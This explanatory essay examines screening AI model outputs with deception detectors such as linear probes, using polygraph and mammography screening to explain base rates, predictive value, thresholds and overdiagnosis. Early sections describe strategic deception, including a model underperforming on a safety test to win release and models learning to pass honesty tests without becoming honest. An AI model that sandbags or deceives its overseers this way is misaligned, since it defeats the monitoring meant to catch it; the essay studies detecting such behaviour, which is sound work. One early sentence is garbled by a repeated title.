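# Screening AI Models for Deception: Lessons from the Polygraph and from Cancer Screening

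## Screening, lie detectors and the arithmetic of rare events

A deception detector scores a language model's responses by how likely they are to be deceptive. Screening means testing a large group to find the few members who have a particular condition. Running a deception detector on all of a model's everyday responses is therefore screening, at least if most of those responses are honest. People have faced the same kind of problem for decades when giving polygraph tests to employees who handle secrets and when testing healthy people for cancer.

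Most research on deception detectors targets strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This includes a model that underperforms on a safety test because it has worked out that a poor score will get it released, but not one that simply gets a date wrong. On Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) write that a detector would be useful in practice because operators have nothing to act on when a model conceals a wrong goal, whereas they can respond if it pursues the goal openly.

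Reading what the model writes may not be enough to find such cases. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) points to a trap in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026)

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* points out that rewarding a model for passing behavioural tests of honesty may make it better at passing the tests without making it more honest. Researchers are therefore interested in what happens inside the model while it writes.

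### From activations to a flag

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, but if the activations from honest and dishonest responses differ in some regular way, a simple statistical method can detect the difference.

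A probe is a method of this sort: a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. It has one weight for each number in the list. For a response of n tokens, with activations x₁ to xₙ at one chosen layer and weights w, the score is

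score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The system multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages these sums over the tokens. A standard function then converts this average to a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Kramár and colleagues use this method to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than lies, but the mechanism is the same. It requires little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Having a second, comparably capable model read everything could double the computation, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check every response.

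The weights come from labelled examples. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a method from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who put an instruction either to be honest or to deceive before each of a collection of short factual statements. They cut off the last five words of each statement, ran the rest through the model, and recorded the activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens. The activations are labelled "honest" or "deceptive" according to the instruction, and training adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as they can.

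In use, the probe scores each token of the model's answer, excluding any written reasoning, and averages these scores to get a score for the whole answer. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of responses to a standard set of everyday instructions scored above it.

Cooney and colleagues developed another probe, which reads the model's activations when it answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception and found that all were linear and differed most in their training data. Black-box monitors, often a second language model acting as judge, read only the text and use no activations. The accuracy measures below apply equally to probes and black-box monitors.

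### Screening and investigation

*A short guide to cancer screening*, from the World Health Organization's European office, describes screening tests as a way to find early cancer, or its precursors, in people without symptoms, so that diagnosis and treatment can follow. WHO separates this from early diagnosis, which starts when a patient notices a symptom. The same laboratory test might be used in both situations, but on different groups of people.

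Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a patient who comes to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever is fairly likely to have the disease being tested for, while a person tested at random has only the general population's chance of having it. A positive result is therefore much more likely to be correct for the patient with the rash.

The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose an engineer notices that a model reported running tests that don't appear in the log, and applies a detector to that one report. This is an investigation, because it covers few cases and the engineer already had a reason for suspicion. Applying the detector to every response the model gives that day is screening. A developer who measured how informative a flag was in investigations would learn little about how informative it is in screening, as the arithmetic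 below shows.

### Counting right and wrong flags

In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen for easy counting, a detector screens 10,000 responses, of which 1 in 100 is deceptive. It flags 90% of the deceptive responses and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

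The base rate is the share of all cases that are deceptive, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, 495 in 9,900, or 5%. Specificity is the share of honest cases that it does not flag, the other 95%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated within one column of the table, where the cases are either all deceptive or all honest, but an operator does not know which kind a given case is.

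The operator sees only whether a response was flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged responses that are deceptive, here 90 in 585, or about 15%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged responses that are honest, here 9,405 in 9,415, or 99.9%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 99% of the responses were honest to begin with. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert review of polygraph testing in the United States, also uses a false positive index, the number of false alarms for each true case found. In this example the index is 5.5.

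With p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is

PPV = p·Se / (p·Se + (1−p)·FPR)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are deceptive and flagged, 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. The denominator adds the share that are honest and flagged, 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, for a total of 0.0585. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0585 gives 0.154, the same 15%.

Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV only to 17%, but cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would increase it to 48%. The base rate matters more than either. If half the responses were deceptive, as they might be in a laboratory test set, the original detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, the same detector's flags would be right less than 2% of the time.

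Even people who do this arithmetic for their work find it hard. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* cites research by Eddy in which physicians often failed to combine the figures for a breast cancer test correctly. Scientific American describes a similar problem in policing. Welsh police used facial recognition on about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017, and 2,297 of the 2,470 people the software flagged were false alarms. Although the software wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of the crowd, 93% of its flags were wrong.

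### Beating the base rate

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) is an early statement of the problem for psychological tests, which clinicians were using to help decide on patients' diagnosis and treatment. Meehl and Rosen argued that an efficient test must lead to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. Nobody could tell whether most published tests met this standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

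The detector in the table fails this requirement. It classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 responses correctly, or 95%, whereas a rule that calls every response honest gets 99% right. Compared with that rule, each correct flag removes one error and each false alarm adds one. When the condition is rare, a detector therefore makes more correct decisions than that rule only if more than half of its flags are right.

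But the rule that calls everything honest finds no lies, so a higher count of correct decisions is a poor reason to prefer it. That count treats a missed lie and a false alarm as equally bad. The National Research Council rejected percent correct as its measure of polygraph accuracy partly for this reason, and partly because the figure changes with the base rate. If a second look at a flagged response takes little effort and a missed lie could do great harm, five or six false alarms per lie may be acceptable. Meehl and Rosen are still right to demand the base rate, because without it nobody can work out how many false alarms to expect per lie.

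### Thresholds and AUROC

A detector's sensitivity and false positive rate depend on the threshold, the score above which it flags a response. Honest and deceptive responses each produce a spread of scores, and the spreads normally overlap, so some honest responses score higher than some deceptive ones. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more deceptive responses but also flags more honest ones, and raising it does the opposite.

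Swets, Dawes and Monahan explain that this trade-off can be drawn by plotting the percentage of true cases flagged against the percentage of clean cases flagged at each possible threshold. The points form a curve that rises from the lower left corner, where the test flags nothing, to the upper right, where it flags everything. This is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the more sharply it bends towards the upper left, the better the test separates the two groups.

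The area under this curve is the AUROC, which the National Research Council calls the accuracy index A. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare detectors across test sets with different proportions of lies.

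AUROC alone is also not enough to predict how many true and false alarms a day of screening will produce. The National Research Council gives the example of a test with an AUROC of 0.8, which can be run at different thresholds. At a cautious threshold it flags 50% of deceptive people and 12% of truthful ones; at a suspicious threshold, it flags 88% and 50%. Applied to 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, the cautious threshold would produce 50 true flags among 1,238, and the suspicious one 88 among 5,038. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that an operator of a probe deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, and that a probe can rank examples well but still be unusable at the false alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

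### Why the polygraph comes up

Probes are compared to polygraphs partly because both are called "lie detectors", and partly because of an argument laid out in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a forum post about tests of one such probe. People can control what they say much more easily than they can control bodily reactions such as pulse and sweat, which a polygraph measures. Similarly, a deceptive AI system can shape its output, but would probably find it much harder to precisely manipulate the internal activations that a probe reads.

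Both methods are also indirect, because the examiner observes the last step in a causal chain and infers the first. One theory of the polygraph that the National Research Council examined holds that lying causes psychological arousal, which in turn causes the changes in breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin that the instrument records. Similarly, a probe depends on a model's internal representation of a statement as false leaving some trace in the activations.

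Cancer screening belongs in this comparison because doctors, too, test large numbers of mostly unaffected people and have to decide what to do about the positives. The formula for PPV applies unchanged to language models because it doesn't depend on what is being tested. Other lessons from these fields are harder to transfer. A model may change its behaviour in response to a test, whereas a tumour does not adapt to a scan. A developer can also copy a model and repeat the same interview a thousand times from the same starting point, which an examiner cannot do with an employee. So which lessons from the polygraph and from cancer screening also apply to AI models?

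## What the 2003 polygraph review found

In 1998 US officials obtained intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from Department of Energy laboratories. The department had long used the polygraph to investigate particular crimes but had never used it to screen staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The department began screening in March 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said that testing 800 would be enough, but that autumn Congress directed the department to cover 13,000 employees, and the next year it added another group. Some scientists at the weapons laboratories kept criticising the test's scientific basis. In 2001 Congress partly reversed course and told the department to revise its programme in light of a review then under way at the National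 Academy of Sciences.

The department had commissioned that review at the request of Congress, as Fienberg and Stern (2005) recount in *In Search of the Magic Lasso*. It asked the academy's National Research Council to examine the research on the polygraph's validity and reliability, particularly for screening security staff. Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, and none of its members had done polygraph research before. They spent 19 months reading studies, visiting agencies' polygraph facilities and hearing from people on both sides. Those people included the psychologists Charles Honts and William Iacono, who were still publishing opposite conclusions about the test nearly two decades later.

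In a comparison question test, as the National Research Council describes it, a polygraph examiner compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the matter at issue. Comparison questions, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?", make most people somewhat uneasy. Examiners expect a truthful person to react more strongly to the comparison questions, and a deceptive person to react more strongly to the relevant ones. In a criminal case, the relevant question can be as precise as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" In screening, there is no known event to ask about, so the examiner has to ask something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. People may disagree about what would count as a yes to such a question.

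### Fifty-seven studies of specific incidents

Only 57 studies met the National Research Council's minimum standards for estimating accuracy. All dealt with specific incidents, typically mock crimes that some participants had committed on the researchers' instructions. Four simulated screening, but only in that examiners asked general questions after the mock crime.

Fifty of the 57 reports came from laboratories. They covered 52 groups of participants, mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers, who took 3,099 tests in all. For each group the National Research Council calculated the accuracy index A, or AUROC. The median was 0.86, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.81 to 0.91. The other seven reports used 582 tests from the case files of police and polygraph examiners and compared the results with confessions or other strong evidence of what had happened. Their median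 was 0.89, statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory median.

Results varied widely around these medians. Among studies with a false positive rate of roughly 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. Small samples account for some of this variation, since the median laboratory group had only 48 people, but the differences were too large for chance alone. The committee looked for other explanations in test type, study quality and funding source, with little success. Accuracy had not improved over the years and, if anything, was slightly lower in newer studies.

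The committee found that most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health would normally require before funding research. It also believed that the range of 0.81 to 0.91 overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, because laboratory tests are more controlled than real ones and examiners in the field often know the evidence against a suspect. Still, it accepted that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when examinees have not trained to beat the test.

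The committee had even less evidence on screening. In one experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners asking general questions failed to identify 66% of the guilty participants. In another, they caught more of them but had little success identifying which offence each had committed. A validation study of the Department of Energy's own screening test, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, gave an A of 0.90, though its procedure allowed examiners to remove some false alarms from the data. The only available study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It did not meet the committee's minimum standards, and its A of 0.81 was in the bottom quarter of the values the committee had collected. The committee concluded that the polygraph is almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigations, but had no good estimate of how much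 less.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council committee therefore calculated the expected results of screening with a test more accurate than anyone had reason to expect. Its example has 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph with an A of 0.90. The table gives the results at two thresholds.

| | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
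|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Threshold set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail the test and 8 of them are spies, so the PPV is 0.5%. The results don't show which 8. With the stricter threshold, 8 of the 10 spies pass and go back to work. Only 41 people fail, which is a manageable number to investigate. The test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that trusted everyone would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

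One spy per 1,000 employees is probably too high. The National Research Council mentions that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if there were ten times as many spies, the rate would be 1 in 10,000, and investigators would have to look into about ten times as many innocent people per spy as in the example.

### The false positive index

The committee summarised results like these with the false positive index, or false alarms per true case. In the table the index is 1,598/8, or about 200, at the threshold that catches most spies, and 39/2, or about 20, at the stricter one. In the notation of the formula for PPV,

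index = (1−p)/p × FPR/Se

(1−p)/p is the number of innocent people for every guilty one, which is 999 when 1 person in 1,000 is a spy. FPR/Se is the rate at which the test flags innocent people divided by the rate at which it flags guilty ones. Here the test flags 16% of innocent employees and 80% of spies, so the ratio is 0.2 and the index is 999 × 0.2, or about 200. The PPV is 1/(1 + index).

The accuracy index and the threshold affect the result only through the ratio FPR/Se. To calculate it, the committee assumed that the scores of truthful and deceptive people form two bell curves of equal width. For a test with an A of 0.80, the centres of these curves are 1.19 standard deviations apart. If an examiner sets the threshold at the centre of the deceptive group's curve, half of the deceptive people score above it. The same threshold is 1.19 standard deviations above the average for truthful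 people, so about 11.7% of them also exceed it, and FPR/Se is about 0.23. The committee chose this model for its simplicity and warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally, but thought any plausible alternative would give results of the same order of magnitude.

The National Research Council calculated the index for a range of cases. These are its values for a threshold that catches half of the deceptive people:

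| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 41 | 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 | 545 |

Improving a test from an A of 0.60, not much better than guessing, to 0.90 cuts the number of false alarms per true case by a factor of about eight. That would be a huge improvement for polygraph research, which had made no visible progress in decades. But using the same test on a group in which 1 in 1,000 people is guilty, instead of half, multiplies the number of false alarms per true case by about 1,000.

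The committee used the column for A = 0.80 to contrast criminal suspects with employees. If police test only suspects who, on the other evidence, have an even chance of being guilty, there are 0.23 false alarms for each guilty suspect caught, and a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive. If an agency gives the same test, with the same threshold, to employees of whom 1 in 1,000 is a spy, there are 232 false alarms for each spy caught, and an employee who fails has only a 0.4% chance of being deceptive.

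A detective and a security officer could therefore disagree about whether the polygraph works even if both report their experience accurately. The National Research Council warned that people satisfied with the test in criminal investigations should not assume it is fit for screening. The committee also noted that the same arithmetic applies to any diagnostic method of similar accuracy, so replacing the polygraph with a brain scan or a voice analyser would help only if the replacement were much more accurate.

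### Suspicious and friendly thresholds

No choice of threshold solves this problem. With what the committee called a "suspicious" threshold, the test flags people on fairly weak signs of deception, so most spies fail, but so do many innocent employees. With a "friendly" threshold, it flags very few people, and most spies pass.

A suspicious threshold takes up investigators' time and also harms morale, retention and recruitment. The National Research Council cites a commission on FBI security, headed by the former FBI director William Webster, which reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly. The committee also expected some valuable staff to leave and some good candidates not to apply, for fear of failing the test even if they answered truthfully.

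Agencies seemed mostly to have chosen friendly thresholds, which flag few people, although the committee had only anecdotal evidence of how they set them. The Department of Defense reported that of 8,784 people who took its counterintelligence polygraph, 290, or 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. After the FBI discovered that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% of them had results that remained unresolved. Rates this low mean that few innocent employees are flagged, but they also imply that the tests miss most spies. In the committee's bell-curve model, a polygraph that flags 3% of innocent people catches about a quarter of guilty people if its A is 0.80, and slightly less than half if its A is 0.90. The committee thought that even if Hanssen had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying, they probably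 would not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

Webster's commission proposed to test only the staff who could do the most harm, and wrote that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The committee agreed with the proposal but not with the reason. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms in total, but each innocent person who takes the test is as likely to fail as before. The chance that a person who fails is innocent also stays the same, unless the agency can pick out a group in which spies are more common, which would lower it.

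The National Research Council concluded that neither a strict nor a lenient threshold was acceptable for the Department of Energy, because a strict one would falsely implicate too many loyal employees and a lenient one would miss too many serious threats. It also concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for any federal agency to rely on for employee screening. Its committee did not tell agencies to abandon the test, and accepted that screening might deter some spies or prompt admissions. It advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, since no more accurate follow-up test existed. The committee left elected officials to decide how many wrongly suspected employees are worth one captured spy, which is a question of values.

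### The profession's reply

When the review came out, Frank Horvath, a professor of criminal justice at Michigan State University, responded in CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work*. He rejected the idea that errors make a test useless for screening, and asked what the government would use instead to catch a spy. The committee agreed that no available technique had outperformed the polygraph. That may make the polygraph the best test available, but an agency could also choose not to screen, or spend the money on other kinds of security.

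The American Polygraph Association, the largest association of examiners in the United States, defended the test's accuracy. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cited 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy figures from 80% to 98%. It conceded that most of them concerned specific events, but argued that there was no reason to expect a substantial drop in accuracy for screening tests, because they record the same bodily reactions and may rest on the same psychological principles. The committee had expected such a drop, chiefly because screening questions are vague. But even if the polygraph caught 98% of spies and cleared 98% of innocent people, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every spy caught if 1 in 1,000 people tested were spies. If both figures were 80%, it would raise about 250.

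Another defence compares the polygraph with medical tests, which people accept even though they are also sometimes wrong. The American Polygraph Association (2003) published such a comparison by Philip Crewson in its journal. Crewson had completed it for the Defense Department's polygraph institute in 2001, before the committee reported, and drew on 198 studies of polygraph, medical and psychological tests. The medical tests in the field studies were all forms of imaging, such as X-rays and ultrasound. The averages for the field studies of polygraph and medical tests were as follows.

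| | Polygraph: sensitivity | Polygraph: specificity | Medical: sensitivity | Medical: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or investigation | 92% | 83% | 83% | 88% |
| Screening | 59% | 90% | 79% | 94% |

In investigations, the polygraph does about as well as medical imaging. Crewson warned against relying too heavily on these numbers, because the comparison did not use a systematic search or account for the quality of the studies. It also left inconclusive results out of the accuracy figures, which favors tests that are often inconclusive. On screening, the comparison supports the committee. The polygraph averages for screening come from only two field studies and are worse than the medical averages on both measures. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they imply about 170 false alarms per true case, compared with about 76 for the medical tests.

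Some practitioners have moved closer to the committee's view of how to use polygraph results. *Integration of Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening into the Police Selection Process*, a 2009 guide for police psychologists by Handler, Honts and colleagues, says that supporters and opponents could each find backing in the review. The five writers, including a past president of the American Polygraph Association, want police forces to set screening thresholds for high sensitivity and then give a more specific test to the people who fail, an approach they trace to Meehl and Rosen. They call it misguided to reject a job applicant on a polygraph result alone.

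Researchers still disagree about the accuracy of the comparison question test. Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, who had reviewed a draft of the committee's report, argue in *Current status of forensic lie detection* (2019) that the quality of research on the test had changed little since 2003 and that the committee's main conclusions still stood. They also accuse supporters of the test's forensic use of misrepresenting the review. By contrast, Honts, Thurber and Handler conclude in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (2021) that the test can be accurate, that laboratory results generalise, and that the published literature shows no sign of bias towards positive findings.

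Honts and colleagues deliberately set broad inclusion criteria and pooled 138 datasets, many more than the committee had accepted. Their overall effect size, a measure of how strongly the test's results correlate with the truth, was 0.69 with inconclusive results counted. This is on a different scale from the committee's median A of 0.86, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the polygraph has got better or worse. The effect tended to be larger when participants were more motivated, which gives some support to examiners who say that low-stakes laboratory studies underestimate the test, a claim for which the committee had found no good evidence. But pooling more studies doesn't correct the flaws in weak ones, and their coauthor Handler worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection technology. Honts and colleagues also write that problems within the polygraph profession lower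 the test's accuracy in the field.

This dispute matters less for screening because both papers concern the forensic use of the polygraph, where base rates are high and a moderately accurate test can be informative. The committee's screening example already assumed an A of 0.90, above the median in both its laboratory and its field data, and still produced 200 false alarms for each spy caught. A favourable meta-analysis would change the conclusion about screening only if it showed that the polygraph was far more accurate than the committee assumed when examiners ask general questions of people who are nearly all innocent.

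### Screening after the review

Other agencies continued to use the polygraph for screening. A 2006 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, found that the FBI and the federal drug and firearms agencies had given about 28,000 polygraph tests to job applicants between fiscal years 2002 and 2005. In the federation's view, the scientific criticism had almost no effect on government policy. By 2009, according to Handler and colleagues, the federal government had more than 20 polygraph programmes for screening applicants, employees and contractors.

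The Department of Energy did not change its policy until October 2006, and some members of Congress criticised its first attempts. The Congressional Research Service lists five grounds for testing under the new rule. The department tests people when a counterintelligence evaluation suggests, for example, a secret relationship with a foreign power, or when it is investigating a specific incident. It also tests staff whose work involves another agency that requires a polygraph, staff whose new agency asks for one as a condition of an assignment, and staff it selects at random for a counterintelligence evaluation. The number of employees subject to testing fell from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. The department could also no longer deny anyone access to information or programmes solely because of a polygraph result.

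Only some of this is testing for specific cause, although the department described it all that way. An employee with an unexplained foreign contact is more likely than average to be a spy, so a failed test means more than it did under general screening. But an employee who is picked at random, or who is tested only because a posting elsewhere requires it, is no more likely than average to be a spy. Testing those employees is still screening, with the same low base rate, and most of the failed tests are still false alarms.

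## What cancer screening has shown about false alarms and overdiagnosis

Most people who fail a screening polygraph are innocent, and most women whom radiologists recall after a mammogram do not have breast cancer. Yet experts support mammography much more than polygraph screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that reviews preventive care, recommends in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) that women at average risk have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Mammography has more support partly because of the test itself and the base rate, and partly because of what happens to a woman after a positive result.

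### One thousand mammograms

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US mammography registries, records what happens to women after screening. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) used the consortium's data on 458,175 examinations from 2011 to 2018. All used tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, now the most common method in the United States. The results below are scaled to 1,000 examinations.

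| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.8 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Not recalled | 0.8 | 915.8 | 916.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 993.4 | 1,000 |

Radiologists recall about 83 women for more tests, and about 6 of them have cancer, a positive predictive value of 6.9%. Further imaging clears most of the others. About 14 women have a biopsy, and about 9 of those biopsies find no cancer.

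Mammography raised 13.5 false alarms for every cancer found. The polygraph in the National Research Council's example raised about 200 for every spy caught, at the threshold that caught most of them. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. 6.6 women in 1,000 have cancer, but only 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, which reduces the number of false alarms per case found by a factor of 6.6. Mammography is also the better test. Its false positive rate divided by its sensitivity is 0.09, compared with 0.2 for the polygraph, which reduces the number by a further factor of slightly more than 2.

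The 0.8 cancers in the second row of the table are those the radiologist did not flag but that were found within a year. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds an interval cancer. According to USPSTF, the radiologist missed some interval cancers at the last examination, while others developed afterwards. The number therefore depends on how long researchers follow up. The UK's national programme had 3.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years, according to Radiology Today. Interval cancers have a worse prognosis than those found by screening.

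Radiologists can reduce interval cancers by recalling more women. The UK programme recalled an average of 4.56%, and interval cancers were more common where recall rates were lower. Stephen Duffy's team at Queen Mary University of London estimated that avoiding one interval cancer would take 80 to 84 additional recalls. Countries make this trade-off differently, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives recall rates of 10–12% in the United States and about 3–7% in organised European programmes.

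Studying this trade-off requires a record of missed cancers. The consortium has one because it links its mammograms to state and regional cancer registries, which record a woman's cancer even if a different hospital finds it. Another large US collection, the National Mammography Database, has no such link. Onega and colleagues point out that it can therefore report recall rates and PPV but not sensitivity.

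### Ten years of screening

A woman who follows the guidelines has many mammograms, and each can produce a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is f at each examination, and the examinations are independent, the chance of at least one in n examinations is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied nearly 3 million examinations of about 900,000 women. With tomosynthesis, 6.8% of annual examinations led to a false recall. The formula gives a 51% chance of at least one false recall over ten years. The researchers estimated 49.6%, using a model that included age, breast density and deaths. Women screened every two years had a higher false recall rate, 8.5% per examination, but only five examinations over the ten years. For them, the formula gives 36% and the model 35.7%.

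The risk also varies with breast density. Among women in their forties who have annual tomosynthesis, Ho and colleagues estimated the ten-year chance of a false recall at 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. All of these figures exclude a woman's first mammogram, after which radiologists recall about one woman in five. USPSTF's models predict 1,376 false positives per 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, or more than one each on average.

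Most false alarms end with more imaging, but over ten years of annual tomosynthesis, about 17% of women receive at least one unnecessary recommendation to return for imaging after six months, and 11% at least one for a biopsy that finds no cancer. The wait can mean anxiety, medical bills and lost work time, and a biopsy can cause pain, infection and scarring. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that a false alarm may increase women's anxiety and distress, even if only temporarily. *Screening for breast cancer with mammography*, a 2013 review by Peter Gøtzsche and Karsten Juhl Jørgensen for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, gives a more pessimistic estimate. If 2,000 women are invited to screening over ten years, it estimates, more than 200 will suffer important distress because of false alarms, with anxiety and uncertainty that can last for years.

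### Real cancers that would never have mattered

Later tests can correct a false positive, but overdiagnosis is harder to detect because the test result is right. A biopsy confirms that a woman has cancer, but the cancer would never have caused symptoms in her lifetime if screening had not found it. This can happen because the tumour does not progress, or because it progresses so slowly that she dies of something else first.

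Doctors cannot tell which of their patients have a tumour that would never have caused harm, and no further test can show them. They usually treat every patient, so some women have surgery, radiotherapy or years of hormone treatment they did not need. An overdiagnosed patient may also believe that screening saved her life.

Sensitivity and PPV both count an overdiagnosed cancer as a success. In the table above, the 5.8 cancers found include any that were overdiagnosed. A more sensitive scanner that found more such tumours would score better on both measures while doing more harm. The nearest equivalent for a deception detector would be flagging a real but harmless deception.

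### Why estimates run from 0% to 54%

Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only across a group. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) reports that published estimates for breast cancer range from 0% to 54%. The estimates vary partly because researchers use different denominators. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cancers in an unscreened group and 130 in a screened group of the same size, and the 30 extra cancers are all overdiagnosed. Suppose also that screening found 80 of the 130. The rate of overdiagnosis is then 30% of the cancers expected without screening, 23% of all cancers in the screened group, or 38% of those found by screening.

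The example uses the excess-incidence method, which compares the number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups. Its weakness is that screening also finds cancers that would have caused symptoms a few years later, and these look like extra cases until similar cancers are diagnosed in the unscreened group. A fair comparison therefore needs long follow-up and a control group that is never screened, and few studies have both. USPSTF puts overdiagnosis at about 11% to 19% of diagnosed cancers in randomised trials that came close to this standard. An independent UK panel that reviewed breast screening in 2012 also relied on trials of this kind.

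Studies of whole populations tend to give higher figures. Denmark suited this kind of study because for many years it offered organised screening to only about 20% of its population. Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, compared areas with and without the programme and found 35% overdiagnosis among women aged 50 to 69, before adjusting for other differences.

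Ryser and colleagues used the other main approach, the lead-time method, on the records of 35,986 women, 718 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer. They first estimated how long tumours remain detectable before causing symptoms. If a woman has three clear mammograms and the fourth shows cancer, the tumour either appeared after the third or was there earlier and the radiologist missed it. The combination of tumour growth and test sensitivity that best fit thousands of such histories gave an average of 6.6 years between when a progressive tumour becomes detectable and when it causes symptoms. They then used life tables to calculate how many women would die of other causes during that period.

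An estimated 15.4% of the cancers found by screening every two years from age 50 to 74 are overdiagnosed, or about 1 in 7, with an uncertainty range of 9.4% to 26.5%. Tumours that would never progress account for 6.1 percentage points, and tumours in people who would die of another cause before having symptoms account for the other 9.3. The second group grows with age, and the overdiagnosed share rises from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last.

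The lead-time method's estimates depend on how it models the disease. Critics objected that older models assumed every tumour eventually progresses. The objection was justified, because when Ryser and colleagues made the same assumption, their estimate fell to 10.9%. But correcting the flaw still left the estimate far below 35%. Ryser and colleagues suspect that most overdiagnosis involves ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. These lesions make up about a fifth of the cancers that screening finds, and 70% to 80% of them may progress very slowly or never. Overdiagnosis of these lesions alone would account for about 15% of the cancers that screening finds.

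### Prostate and thyroid cancer

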